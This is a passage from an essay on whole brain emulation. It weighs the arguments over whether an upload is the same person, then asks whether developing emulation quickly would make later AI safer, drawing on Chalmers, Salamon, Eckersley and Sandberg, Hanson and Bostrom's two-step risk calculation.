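His case against surviving an upload imagines a nondestructive procedure that creates a digital version of a man called Dave, DigiDave, and leaves the biological one, BioDave, alive. Most people would say that BioDave is still Dave and that DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave isn't Dave while the original lives, it is hard to see how destroying the original could turn him into Dave. Destructive uploading would then kill Dave and create a replica of him.

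The case for survival begins with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with artificial parts each month for 100 months. No single step seems to end his life, and if every step preserves him, he is still Dave when his brain is wholly artificial. The surgeons could also do the same work in a year, an hour or a second. If Dave survives at all those speeds, it seems he would also survive having his whole brain replaced at once.

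Both arguments have weak points. An optimist can reply to the BioDave case that Dave splits into two people and survives as both in the way that matters, although they can't both be identical to him. It would then be unclear which of them owns his house. A pessimist can reply to the gradual case that the intermediate stages preserve Dave's identity, so an upload that skips them loses it. Similarly, a ship remains the same ship if its planks are replaced one by one, but a duplicate built from new wood is arguably a different ship. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before a destructive upload.

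Other philosophers are divided too. A 2009 survey asked 931 professional philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a body and builds a duplicate from new matter. In the results Chalmers cites, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies.

Better engineering would not settle whether an upload is conscious or whether it is the original person. Suppose DigiDave passes every test, remembers Dave's childhood and insists that he is conscious and is Dave. A functionalist expects this, but so do a biological theorist and someone who believes destructive uploading is death, because an accurate copy of Dave would say what Dave would say. Chalmers predicts that most people would stop doubting once their friends and relatives had artificial brain parts and seemed unchanged. He may be right, but people would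 stop doubting even if their doubts were correct.

These questions matter less to someone who only wants a productive worker than to someone deciding whether to upload, because the answers could determine whether that person lives or dies. If uploading came later, people would at least have more time to think about them.

### Should anyone speed up emulation?

One reason to develop emulations quickly is that they might lead to safer AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon presented work with Carl Shulman and argued that emulations would be a fairly familiar kind of mind, with human values. They could also give careful developers more time. If one country were four years ahead of its rivals and its emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, the emulations would have 4,000 years of thinking time to work on safety. Eth adds that psychologists and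 psychiatrists already know something about spotting dangerous tendencies in human minds.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) also thought earlier emulation would probably be safer because slow computers would make its effects more gradual. If emulation arrived after decades of hardware progress, enormous numbers of fast copies could appear almost at once. Hanson made a similar point in 1994 and added that a delay would increase inequality, since the first few uploads could run so fast and copy themselves so cheaply that latecomers would find no work.

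Existing supercomputers are already fast enough for simple model neurons, so the advantage of slow computers has shrunk. Emulations that needed far more detail would still have a slower start.

Bostrom's main objection is that emulation would not be the last dangerous step. Emulated researchers would probably go on to build a more powerful AI of another design, so humanity would face two risky transitions instead of one. If e is the risk of catastrophe from emulation and a is the risk from the AI that follows, the total risk is

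1 − (1 − e)(1 − a).

Suppose building AI directly carries a 20% risk and emulation carries 5%. Emulating first would be worthwhile only if the emulated researchers could reduce the risk of building AI afterward from 20% to below about 16%. Eth thinks they could, because they would be more capable than biological researchers. Nobody has a good estimate of any of these numbers, and competition between companies running emulations might increase the later risk.

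The hope for human-like AI also depends on which humans it resembles. Mineault and colleagues see people as a useful model because they cope well with unfamiliar situations and can cooperate. But they note that people also wage war and favour their own groups, and recommend copying selected abilities rather than whole minds. Salamon warned that editing emulated brains could quickly make them inhuman, and that a government could keep restoring a saved version of someone to preserve the goals it wanted.

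Some of the dangers would be to the copies themselves. Hanson imagined thieves stealing one copy of an upload and torturing millions of duplicates into working as slaves. Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation much more likely to destabilise international politics if computing power is easy to steal. The research could also cause harm before anyone copied a person. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) treats the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy, presumably with how we should treat the real animal.

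Most of the argument for hurrying assumes that emulation could arrive before very capable AI. Median forecasts put a human emulation around 2125, so more funding alone is unlikely to make it arrive first. Salamon mentioned another possibility, using a limited AI to develop emulation and then having the emulations help design more advanced AI. This would require developers to stop improving a very useful AI while they waited for the first human emulations. If they could agree to that, they could also use the time to make the AI itself safer, without having to solve uploading first.
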